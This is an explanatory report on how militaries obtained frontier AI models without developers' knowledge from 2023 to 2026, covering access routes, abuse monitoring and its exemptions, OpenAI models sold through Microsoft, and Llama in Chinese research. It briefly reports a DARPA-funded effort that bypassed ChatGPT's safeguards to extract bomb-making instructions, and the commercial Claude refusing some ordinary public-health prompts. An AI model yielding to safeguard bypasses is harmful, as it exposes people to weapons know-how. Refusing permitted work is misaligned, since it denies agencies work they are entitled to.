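# Military uses of frontier AI models that surfaced without the developer, 2024 to 2026

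## How a commercial model reaches a military user, and who can see it being used

Large language models learn patterns from very large collections of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents, write software and carry out tasks in other programs. OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Llama) train some of the most capable ones, often called frontier models, and offer them for general use. Armed forces use them too. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). The government has also called the department the Department of War since September 2025.

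The companies announced some military uses of their models themselves. Others came to light between 2024 and 2026 through journalists, leaked records, academic papers, unnamed officials and court filings. They involved OpenAI models that the Pentagon and the Israeli military obtained through Microsoft, Llama in Chinese military research, and Claude in the US raid on Venezuela in January 2026 and in the Iran war. Some companies say they could not see what the military was doing with their models. Whether that is plausible depends largely on how the model reached the user.

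Here, a developer is the company that trains a model, and an intermediary is any company between the developer and the military user. Intermediaries include cloud platforms, which host a model on their own servers and sell access to it; integrators, which build a model into a larger system for the customer; and resellers, which mostly handle the purchase. Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, reported that OpenAI had teamed up with the reseller Carahsoft, which helps US agencies buy from private companies with little paperwork. The Pentagon then had 83 active contracts for generative AI work. OpenAI was not among the named contractors, but Lazzaro pointed out that its work might be listed under another firm's name, so procurement records are a poor guide to whose model an agency is using.

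Visibility means what a company can find out about how its model is used, through logs of prompts (what the user sends) and outputs (what the model returns), reports, staff on site, or a contractual right to ask. A usage policy is the written list of what customers may and may not do with the model. Abuse monitoring means that software or people check prompts and outputs for forbidden uses.

### The four routes

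The simplest arrangement is an account with the developer. Prompts travel over the internet to the developer's servers, and by default the developer can keep them. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for most uses of its API for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the labels that its automatic classifiers attach. Customers can apply to have their content left out of the logs. Approved customers are responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies, though OpenAI can withdraw the exemption for particular models, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. The developer also controls the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists the measures the company may take against a customer it suspects of a violation, from a warning to ending access.

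A cloud platform puts another company's servers between the developer and the user. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud, does not share customers' prompts with OpenAI, and monitors for abuse itself, though it leaves part of that monitoring off in its cloud for the US government. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Claude and other models through a service called Bedrock, where data retention rules vary by model. AWS retains nothing for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it keeps all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive the content, according to AWS's documentation page *Data retention*. The page also warns of differences between regions.

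For a few days in June 2026, Anthropic asked for more access to customer data on Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that anyone using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 there had to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that the whole value of Bedrock lay in its neutrality between customers and model makers. Within three days of the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to both models, citing a US export-control directive. AWS has since dropped the sharing requirement. A developer can therefore require data sharing as a condition of sale on another company's cloud, if customers accept it, and can have a whole model withdrawn there. The platform normally handles action against a single customer. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*,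 AWS reserves the right to suspend customers who break applicable terms or fail to answer its questions, and its automatic checks look for breaches of the model provider's policies as well as AWS's own.

Cloud platforms also reach classified networks, which are government networks for secret information with no connection to the public internet. Microsoft (2025) announced that its OpenAI service had US authorisation at every classification level, up to top secret.

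A military user who gets a model through an integrator may work only in the integrator's software, which calls the model in the background. The most important integrator here is Palantir, a US company that builds data-analysis systems for governments. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that Anthropic made Claude available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform cleared up to "secret". The US military has used Claude mainly through Palantir's data and targeting software, Maven Smart System, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Prompts and logs stay inside the classified network, and Anthropic can neither read the Pentagon's prompts nor shut down a model deployed there. The usage policy applies through a contract with the partner company and may be looser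 than the public one.

These arrangements can be combined. In August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir partnered to offer AI services, including GPT-4, to US defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments, which put two companies between OpenAI and the user.

Anyone who has an open-weight model's files and suitable computers can run it without a supplier. The files contain the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Meta distributes Llama this way, with conditions. Llama 3 users agree to Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, the *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to follow such a policy, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids military, warfare and espionage uses. But a user who runs the files on private machines need not send Meta anything, and Meta has no account to close. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)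 treats the risks of released weights as irreversible and the safeguards built into them as relatively easy to remove.

The table gives the usual position. Individual contracts can change any cell in it.

| Route | Who holds prompts and logs | Whose usage policy binds the user | Who could cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer, unless it has exempted the customer | The developer's | The developer |
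| Cloud platform | The customer and the platform; normally not the developer | The platform's terms, sometimes with the developer's policy on top | The platform; the developer can have a model withdrawn |
| Integrator's product on a classified network | The government and the contractors running the system | The policy in the developer's contract with its partner, often in a tailored version | The government or those contractors; the developer can end the contract or withhold new models |
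| Downloaded open weights | The user alone | The developer's licence and policy | Nobody, in practice |

### One prompt on each route

In a hypothetical case, an analyst in a military intelligence unit pastes two hundred intercepted text messages into a commercial model and asks for a one-page summary, with the names of everyone who mentions a certain bridge.

If the unit has an ordinary OpenAI account, the messages, the request and the summary go into OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log, where they may stay for up to 30 days and the company could find them. If the unit has an exemption, the log leaves out the text. Either way, secret intercepts should never be sent by this route, because it runs over the public internet.

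If the unit rents the model from a cloud platform, any record of its use belongs to the platform. On Bedrock with Fable 5.1, AWS would keep the messages and the summary for up to 30 days, and an AWS employee might read them if a classifier flagged them. With Opus 4.8, AWS would keep nothing afterwards. Anthropic would not receive a copy in either case.

On a classified network, the analyst types the request into the integrator's software. Any record of the request is on that network, alongside the intercepts. The developer could learn of the request only from a partner, a cleared employee, an official or a journalist.

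When a military unit runs a model from downloaded weights, its requests never leave its own machines. The unit decides whether to log them, and the developer may not know that the unit has the model.

A developer with a complete log of prompts may still be unable to tell what a military user is doing. For example, a log might contain intercepted messages and a request to summarise them and name the people who mention a bridge. A reviewer could not tell from the text whether the names were going into a background file or onto a list of targets. A classifier that looks for weapon designs or malicious code probably would not flag the request, because summarising is one of the most common uses of a language model. Without the prompts, though, the developer would have much less evidence.

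### Contract rules and technical controls

Under a usage policy, the customer or an intermediary promises not to do certain things, and a breach gives the other side grounds to complain, end the contract or sue. A technical control is a part of the system that acts whether or not anyone keeps that promise, such as a filter that blocks an answer, a server that rejects a revoked key, or training that leads the model to refuse. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they are running, distinguishes technical tools for monitoring, which observe what a system does, from those for enforcement, which constrain it. One form of enforcement it lists is licensing access customer by customer, which only the platform's operator can do.

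Anthropic limits the use of commercial Claude both technically and by contract. It trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept its usage policy. Claude Gov, the family of versions for national security customers, keeps some of these limits, but its monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore described the policy on Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit".

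A company can end up with a rule but no control because a contract needs only a willing counterparty, while a filter requires access to the computers running the model, and on a classified network those belong to someone else. Customers also have practical reasons for wanting fewer filters. In 2025 the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to adapt the service to a public health agency. Military users have this problem more often, since so much of their work resembles what consumer filters are meant to block.

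Armed forces also object to the control a vendor could have over them. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for a vendor's ability to use its policies, updates or withdrawal of service to narrow what a military can decide. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a March 2026 memorandum that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of operations. The court found nothing in the government's record to show how Anthropic could do so. The worry still explains the bargaining, because a mechanism that lets a developer stop a forbidden use could also let it stop a permitted one, and a customer at war may well refuse a system that contains one.

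OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company published in February, a day after reaching the deal, lists cloud-only delivery, safety software under OpenAI's control, classifiers that OpenAI can update, and cleared OpenAI staff. It contrasts this arrangement with those of other laboratories, which it says had relied mainly on usage policies. These are OpenAI's own claims about how its safeguards are designed, and outsiders cannot check how well they work in classified use.

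A purely contractual limit still has some force, because government lawyers read contracts and many officials will keep to terms their department or its contractor has signed. But a developer can't act on a breach it doesn't know about, and on the routes where it lacks technical control, it usually lacks the logs as well. It may then learn of breaches from press reports instead of abuse monitoring.

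### Which cases count

From here on, an episode is a use of a commercial model by armed forces, including their research institutes, that became public through someone other than the developer. Announced partnerships do not count, even when they are military. For example, Anthropic announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that US intelligence agencies could obtain Claude through AWS, and that it had written exceptions into its policy so that selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. Such arrangements matter as background because they created the access that later uses relied on.

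The definition depends on who made the use public. Whether the developer knew about it is a separate question, and often harder to answer. In some cases, a document or the company's own statement shows that it learned of the use afterwards. In others, an unnamed official alleges this, or outsiders infer it from how the model reached the military user, reasoning that a company without logs could not have known. But a developer without logs may still hear about the use from a partner or its own cleared staff.

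An Anthropic executive contacted Palantir to ask whether the Venezuela raid had involved Claude, Scientific American reported. The executive presumably did not have a full answer, but that does not show that nobody else at the company did. Anthropic has disputed that the question was meant as disapproval, and the Pentagon's account in court did not make clear what the executive's concern had been.

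## 2023 and 2024: OpenAI models reach the Pentagon through Microsoft

OpenAI forbade military use of its models until 10 January 2024. By then, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had been selling the same models to US government agencies for seven months under its own terms. The Pentagon's involvement became public gradually, through training slides that a contractor had left on an open website, a procurement document and, in March 2026, unnamed sources who spoke to WIRED.

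### The ban and its removal

OpenAI's policy of February 2023 prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". It also prohibited "high risk government decision-making". The rules in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) applied to "all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services". A customer who broke them repeatedly or seriously could lose its account.

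Reporters soon asked whether OpenAI would enforce the ban. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told a conference that his agency expected to combine its work with "some of that ChatGPT sort of stuff". The agency analyses maps and satellite images for the US military and intelligence services. The Intercept put questions to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), published that May. He passed them to a spokesperson, who would not discuss Chudoba's remarks and answered a question about enforcement with a link to the policy.

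On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies and removed the words "military and warfare". The new rule in *Usage policies* was "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others", and the examples of prohibited uses still included developing or using weapons, along with injuring people and destroying property. In its change log OpenAI recorded only that it had made the policies clearer and more specific to each service. The log in *Usage Policies* (2025) has no entry between February 2023 and January 2024, so the ban on military uses presumably stayed the same between those dates.

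The Intercept reported the change two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the site that the company wanted a short set of universal principles. He would not say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to develop weapons or injure people. He also said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

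OpenAI gave The Washington Times (2024) a more specific explanation when the newspaper asked whether DARPA had broken OpenAI's rules. A DARPA programme had paid for research that bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and extracted bomb-making instructions. OpenAI replied that it had not been clear whether the old policy, which banned "military" uses, would have allowed useful projects like its cybersecurity work.

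Heidy Khlaaf, a machine-learning safety specialist, had written a 2022 paper on such risks with OpenAI researchers. She objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as nobody used its models to develop weapons in the narrow sense. She called that distinction disingenuous, because command software is part of the system that makes a weapon work.

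### Microsoft's slide on battle management

In June 2023, Microsoft opened its OpenAI service to users of Azure Government, its separate cloud for US agencies. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) immediately identified a Pentagon customer, the Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research. An official there confirmed that the centre would experiment with the models, although OpenAI's ban on military use would remain in place for another seven months.

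Microsoft also promoted the models directly to the armed forces. At an Air Force conference in August 2023, Microsoft executive Jason Zander used OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, to generate an image of a chalk map of the United States. Software from a company called Synthetaic then searched aerial photographs for similar images and found real chalk maps on school playgrounds in Milwaukee. The same software had earlier found a Chinese balloon over South Carolina from a hand-drawn sketch.

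On 17 October 2023, Nehemiah Kuhns, a Microsoft technology specialist, gave a presentation that later made headlines. He was speaking at Los Angeles Air Force Base, during an "AI literacy" course for Pentagon staff, and his slides were titled "Generative AI with DoD Data". On one of them he listed military and other federal uses of OpenAI's models, including "Using the DALL-E models to create images to train battle management systems". Battle management systems are command software that gives officers an overview of a fight and helps them coordinate artillery, air strikes and troop movements. The list also included analysing images and video for surveillance.

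Kuhns's slide did not explain how the training would work, but The Intercept took it to mean using synthetic training data. An image generator could produce the many example pictures needed to train software to recognise tank columns or landing strips from the air. Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's generative AI task force and was listed on the slides as a contact, described a similar idea for training drones in a March 2024 interview. Khlaaf doubted that it would work, because models lose accuracy when trained on AI-generated material and DALL-E depicted the physical world poorly.

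Alethia Labs, the contractor that ran the course, had put the slides on its public website, where search engines indexed them. The journalist Jack Poulson found them and published his account in April 2024. According to Poulson, in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*, a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that the files came from the course.

The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* includes both companies' replies. Microsoft said the slide showed potential uses and that it had not begun using DALL-E to train the Pentagon's battlefield software. It did not explain why the slide called the uses "common". OpenAI said it was not involved in the presentation, had not discussed these hypothetical uses with US defence agencies, and had no evidence that anyone had used its models for them. No public document contradicts either company. The slides are good evidence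 of what Microsoft was prepared to offer while OpenAI's ban stood, but they don't show that the Pentagon accepted.

OpenAI's denial covered only one presentation and the uses on one slide. The Intercept lists OpenAI among the companies that presented at the seminar, so the company was describing its products to Pentagon staff while its own policy still ruled out "military and warfare".

### Africa Command's purchase

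The second disclosure concerned an actual purchase by US Africa Command, which runs American military operations across the continent, including drone bases and special forces missions. In a document dated 30 September 2024, which The Intercept obtained and reported on in October, the command explained why it wanted to buy cloud services from Microsoft without considering other suppliers, under an existing $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. It listed "OpenAI tools" among the features that it said were "essential" to its mission and available only from Microsoft. It argued that without Microsoft's AI services it would struggle to draw useful conclusions from large amounts of data and could make decisions too late.

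The Pentagon's information systems agency approved the request. Officials blacked out the price, but the approval shows it was below $15 million. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* describes this as the first confirmed purchase of OpenAI products by a US combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct operations in the field.

The document is firmer evidence than the slides, but it contains less information than the headline implies. The $15 million is a ceiling for the whole package of cloud services, including search and data analysis, and the share for OpenAI's models is unknown. Officials who want to skip a competition also have a reason to call a supplier's features unique and essential. The command wrote almost nothing about what its staff would do with the models.

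The purchase probably broke no OpenAI rule, since the company no longer had a blanket ban on military use. The timing also fits a change in what the government allowed. *Azure OpenAI now authorized as a service at DoD IL4 and IL5* (wesand, 2024), a post on Microsoft's public sector blog, announced that the same Pentagon agency had cleared Microsoft's OpenAI service for sensitive but unclassified defence data on 3 September. OpenAI told The Intercept that it had no partnership with Africa Command and referred questions to Microsoft, which did not immediately respond. OpenAI's statement is consistent with the document, because the command was buying from Microsoft.

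### The 2023 tests

WIRED reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's version of the OpenAI models in 2023, when OpenAI still banned military use. Days before the report, OpenAI had announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. WIRED relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. Telecom Live's digest, *Pentagon quietly began testing OpenAI models in 2023 despite military ban*, adds that OpenAI employees discovered the experiments. The Hans India's summary, *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure*, describes confusion inside OpenAI over whether its ban extended to Microsoft's service.

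Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw confirmed to WIRED that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and was subject to Microsoft's terms. He did not say whether or when the Pentagon had used it. Microsoft added, correctly, that the service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025, but this has little bearing on the report, since staff could have tested the models on unclassified material.

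The central allegation is quite credible. A Pentagon research centre had told Bloomberg in June 2023 that it would run such experiments, although WIRED's sources may have meant different tests. The new material in the 2026 report was an account of what people inside OpenAI noticed, which comes entirely from unnamed sources.

### Who held the prompts

In June 2023 the models ran only in Microsoft's ordinary commercial cloud, while agencies kept their data in Azure Government. Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* explained how to connect the two. An agency took out a subscription in each cloud and kept its application and files on the government side. The application sent users' questions over Microsoft's private network to the model on the commercial side and received the answers the same way, without involving OpenAI's servers.

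Microsoft assured agencies that their queries would not remain in the commercial cloud. But Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023) reported the same month that Microsoft by default stored all prompts and outputs there for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and that its employees could read what the checks flagged. The assurance therefore held only for customers for whom Microsoft had agreed to turn off this storage. Microsoft recommended that government customers apply to have it turned off, and also apply for changes to the filters that block harmful content.

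Kuhns said on a podcast in September 2023 that the commercial service had guardrails against malicious use, but that Microsoft had agreed to let federal customers opt out because of the nature of their work. Poulson asked OpenAI whether this was a way around its ban on military use. OpenAI answered that it did not offer opt-outs from its own usage policies and that he would have to ask Microsoft about Microsoft's policies.

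Microsoft has since revised its terms several times. The version in force when Africa Command wrote its request was *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*. The same document now also covers other developers' models. The main rules compare as follows.

| | June 2023 | Autumn 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default handling of prompts and outputs | Microsoft stores all of them for up to 30 days | The same | Software reviews a sample when it detects signs of abuse; Microsoft keeps a store for human review |
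| Who may read them | Microsoft employees, if flagged | Authorised Microsoft employees, if flagged | Authorised Microsoft employees, if flagged or part of a suspicious pattern |
| Customers with an approved exemption | No storage | No storage, so no human review | No storage or human review; automated review may continue |
| OpenAI's access | Microsoft undertakes not to disclose customer data to third parties | None | None |

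Microsoft's 2024 terms, like its current ones, deny OpenAI access to customers' prompts. An answer on Microsoft's Q&A support forum quotes a slightly earlier version that describes the service as "fully controlled by Microsoft". The 2023 wording is less specific, but the technical arrangement was the same, and nothing suggests that OpenAI could read Pentagon prompts then either.

Microsoft decides who gets the exemption. In 2024 it offered the exemption to customers with sensitive or confidential data "where the likelihood of harmful outputs and/or misuse is low", and required them to attest to specific uses. A hospital fits that description better than a combatant command, although a command might argue that summarising reports carries little risk. Microsoft now considers applications only from customers that are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme. It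 may set stricter conditions for some advanced models.

Microsoft warned customers in 2025 that abuse detection may be less accurate for those exempt from human review. If its software still picks up signs of severe or repeated abuse, the company can slow or suspend the customer's access, or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft's 2024 terms described no automated check that would continue after an exemption.

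Microsoft later brought the models into Azure Government itself, where even less oversight applied. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for that cloud made customers responsible for taking reasonable steps to detect and stop their own misuse. Automatic content filters were on by default, but customers could apply to change them. A Pentagon office using this service would therefore have policed much of its own use, and the service stored no customer data for anyone to inspect later.

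The settings the Pentagon's testers used in 2023 aren't known. If they used the default, Microsoft stored their prompts for up to a month and could have reviewed anything its software flagged. If they got the exemption Microsoft recommended, neither company kept a record of their prompts.

### Whether the ban covered Microsoft's customers

Poulson argued that Microsoft had been "pitching violations" of OpenAI's ban, and Gizmodo called the Azure service a "workaround" in its headline. The best support for this reading is OpenAI's 2023 policy, which applied to all users of its models, not just its services. An Air Force analyst who sent a question to GPT-4 on Azure was using an OpenAI model in the ordinary sense of the words. OpenAI also cited its own policies when reporters asked about the DALL-E slide, which would be odd if it thought they had no bearing on what Microsoft sold.

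Microsoft says the ban never applied to its customers. It told The Intercept in 2024 that Pentagon use of any OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract would fall under Microsoft's usage policies, and Shaw said much the same in 2026. Azure customers had agreed to Microsoft's terms, which contained no general ban on military work. The penalties in OpenAI's policy are consistent with this reading, because OpenAI could suspend only accounts it had issued, and an agency on Azure did not need one.

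The dispute depends on the licence between the two companies, which the press accounts do not quote. If it required Microsoft to pass OpenAI's restrictions on to customers, selling to the Pentagon in 2023 could have broken it. If it did not, Microsoft was free to sell and the ban covered only OpenAI's direct customers. The Hans India describes Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology as broad, and there are no reports that OpenAI protested. Both points favour the second possibility. When Poulson asked Microsoft whether its military business violated the ban, the company refused to comment.

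Even under a licence that carried the ban over, some Pentagon work might have been allowed. The ban gave "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. Training software to find targets plainly fits that description, but summarising research papers at the Defense Technical Information Center hardly does. OpenAI's uncertainty about its DARPA project shows that the company had not settled whether the ban covered all military work.

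On the available evidence, Microsoft probably did not break a rule that bound it. But OpenAI's published policy did not mention that armed forces could get GPT-4 through Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, so anyone who read the policy in 2023 would have concluded that they could not use the model. The same omission mattered again when the Israeli military bought OpenAI models through Azure.

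### When OpenAI learned, and from whom

Altman knew by May 2023 that US intelligence officials were interested in ChatGPT, because The Intercept had asked him about it. In June, Bloomberg reported that a Pentagon centre was about to try the models on Azure. Someone in OpenAI's management probably noticed, given how important Microsoft was to the company, but no account names an executive who knew or says when they found out. It is also not known whether Microsoft told OpenAI which agencies had signed up.

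The only accounts of what OpenAI staff knew are secondhand versions of WIRED's reporting. Telecom Live's digest reports that employees discovered the tests in 2023, but gives no month and does not explain how they found out. The Hans India adds that employees saw Pentagon officials at OpenAI's San Francisco offices during that period. Somebody at OpenAI presumably invited those officials, and so dealt directly with the Pentagon while the ban was in force. The visits may not have concerned Azure, however, because OpenAI was also preparing its cybersecurity work with DARPA.

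Many OpenAI employees learned from the press in January 2024 that the company had dropped the ban, according to The Hans India, and executives discussed it afterwards at a company-wide meeting. At Davos that month, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described the company's military work as cybersecurity projects and preventing suicide among veterans. She was speaking about OpenAI's own projects, and published accounts of her remarks don't mention what Microsoft was selling.

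In April 2024 Poulson asked OpenAI roughly when US military and intelligence agencies had first used its models on Azure. The company declined to answer, without claiming not to know, and told him to talk to Microsoft. Its statement that it had "no evidence" of the uses on the slide is weak reassurance, because under Microsoft's terms OpenAI would not have seen the prompts. Six months later a procurement document showed that Africa Command wanted OpenAI's tools. If OpenAI did not already know of that purchase, it learned of it from The Intercept's request for comment.

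## November 2024: Chinese military researchers build on Meta's Llama

Researchers in China, two of whom worked for the armed forces' leading research body, obtained a model from Meta's Llama family without an intermediary, trained it further on military material and named the result ChatBIT. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no technical means of detecting it. The researchers described their work in a Chinese journal in June 2024, and Reuters reported it on 1 November.

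### The ChatBIT paper

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort to build a chatbot for open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available material. The researchers wrote that existing models invent too much for analysts to rely on them directly. They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 military dialogues they had collected online. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a narrower set of examples.

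In the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang counted six authors from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The journal's record lists four institutions, with three authors at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and one at each of two centres in the Academy.

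Reuters also identified the model as Llama 2 13B. But it gave the release date as February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA, and the researchers wrote "LLaMA-13B" in their abstract. They almost certainly used the first-generation model, which had a different licence from Llama 2.

According to Reuters, ChatBIT outperformed models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. That figure has a weak basis. The abstract reports a comparison with one model, Vicuna-13B, which researchers at several universities had also built from LLaMA. The Vicuna Team (2023) had used GPT-4 to grade several chatbots' answers to 80 questions, in a test they called "fun and non-scientific". Vicuna scored 92% of ChatGPT's total, so the 90% figure refers to ChatGPT, not GPT-4.

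ChatBIT beat Vicuna by 1.6 to 3.2 points on BLEU and ROUGE, presumably on the usual 100-point scales. These measures count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so they are a poor test of whether it is true. Sunny Cheung, a China analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, called ChatBIT powerful in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) and retold a sample answer from the paper. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, Vicuna answered incorrectly, while ChatBIT correctly described the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, which an analyst could have found with a search engine.

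The paper is good evidence that military researchers built a prototype on Llama, but not that any unit used it. The researchers planned to explore using ChatBIT for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, and did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do.

Other Chinese defence researchers worked with Llama in research projects. Staff at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat. Their reward scores, which measure how well a simulated jammer does, rose by about 25 to 31 percent, according to Cheung. Researchers at the state arms maker Norinco studied Llama 2 as a way to direct simulated troops in training exercises.

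### What Meta could see

To build something like ChatBIT, a researcher needs the model's files, from Meta or from anyone else who has a copy, and a local computer to run them on. Fine-tuning changes some of the numbers in the files or adds a small set of new ones. It needs little equipment: the Vicuna Team trained its model on about 70,000 conversations in one day, using eight graphics processors, for around $300. ChatBIT used 100,000 dialogues, so its training was probably a job of similar size, too small to attract attention. The researcher saves the result under a new name, and colleagues use that copy.

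Meta receives no prompts or logs from this use. Even a record of the original download would do little to identify the user, because someone else may have downloaded the files. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US congressional committee raised the same problem in a report on Chinese models, noting that a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products.

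Meta could control such a user only through the licence. Anyone who used the first LLaMA accepted Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which allowed only non-commercial research and forbade use for "military purposes". A breach ended the licence automatically, and disputes belonged in the courts of San Mateo County, California. ChatBIT's makers lost their right to use the model when they broke the terms, but they could still run it from the files they had.

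Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* was wordier and slightly less clear than the first licence. It listed "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" as examples of banned activities that risk death or bodily harm. A user could have argued more easily than under that licence that answering questions about public information carried no such risk.

Meta asked the public to report violations, and its Llama 3 policy gave an email address for reports. ChatBIT was discovered because someone read a paper about it in a Chinese defence journal. The paper's English abstract named both LLaMA-13B and its military purpose, so Meta could have found it with a literature search at any time in the months before Reuters called. It is not known whether anyone at Meta looked. Such a search finds only published work, so a unit that downloaded Llama and published nothing would probably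 have escaped notice.

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which assesses Llama 4, gives Meta no credit for disclosing how it enforces its policies, how many violations it has acted on, or a procedure for reporting misuse. Meta also did not name its largest government contracts.

### Meta's replies and its offer to US agencies

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". In *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, Nover quotes a further statement in which Meta called the alleged role of a "single, and outdated" version of an American model "irrelevant", given China's own spending on AI. Meta could not have deleted the developers' copies of the model, but Nover reports that the company said it had taken action against the developers, which it did not specify.

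The description "outdated" was accurate, since Meta had released Llama 3.2 that September, but "single" was accurate only for ChatBIT, because researchers at the aircraft maker and Norinco had used Llama 2. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, said 100,000 dialogues were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or pieces of words, used to train most models. But Meta had already trained LLaMA-13B on about a trillion tokens, and the Chinese researchers needed to add only the military material. Pineau had better grounds for doubting that they had achieved much.

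On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to the US military. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that the company was "making Llama available to U.S. government agencies", including those working on "defense and national security applications", and to their contractors. He named fourteen partners, among them Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. His examples of uses included aircraft maintenance and Scale AI's work adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Meta extended the offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024).

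Clegg did not mention ChatBIT. The number of partners and Lockheed Martin's own announcement the same day suggest that Meta had prepared the change before Reuters published. Meta kept its general ban with an exception for approved users, and the ban remains in its 2025 policy for Llama 4.

The exception permitted the work of Meta's American partners but did not necessarily let Meta see it. Lockheed Martin (2024) put Llama into a tool that processes data on its own premises. IBM offered Llama to national security agencies in data centres they run themselves.

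Scale AI's Defense Llama quickly drew criticism. In an advertisement, a user asked which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a concrete building with little collateral damage, and the chatbot suggested three. Munitions experts told The Intercept (2024) that the answer contained errors and that no competent targeting team would ask the question. Scale AI replied that the example was not meant to represent the product. It did not answer when asked whether Pentagon customers were using Defense Llama in the way it advertised, and Meta declined to comment.

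### Whether the ban had any force

Cheung called Meta's restrictions "paper tigers" and blamed a trust-based approach to releasing technology. The events of that week support his view. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science had ignored the ban, while American defence companies, which had business and legal reasons to respect it, needed Meta's permission. The ban probably restrained the US military more than the Chinese one. It let Meta disown ChatBIT as unauthorised, but did little to address concerns about what the PLA could do with the model.

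Clegg also defended open release on grounds that did not depend on the ban. He argued that one open standard for AI would probably emerge worldwide, as Linux had in software, whether or not the United States took part, and that it should be American. He said allies would gain cheaper and better tools, which developers everywhere would improve. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, gave Reuters a different reason to doubt that restrictions would work. He thought Chinese and American scientists collaborated too closely for anyone to keep China out of the "cookie jar".

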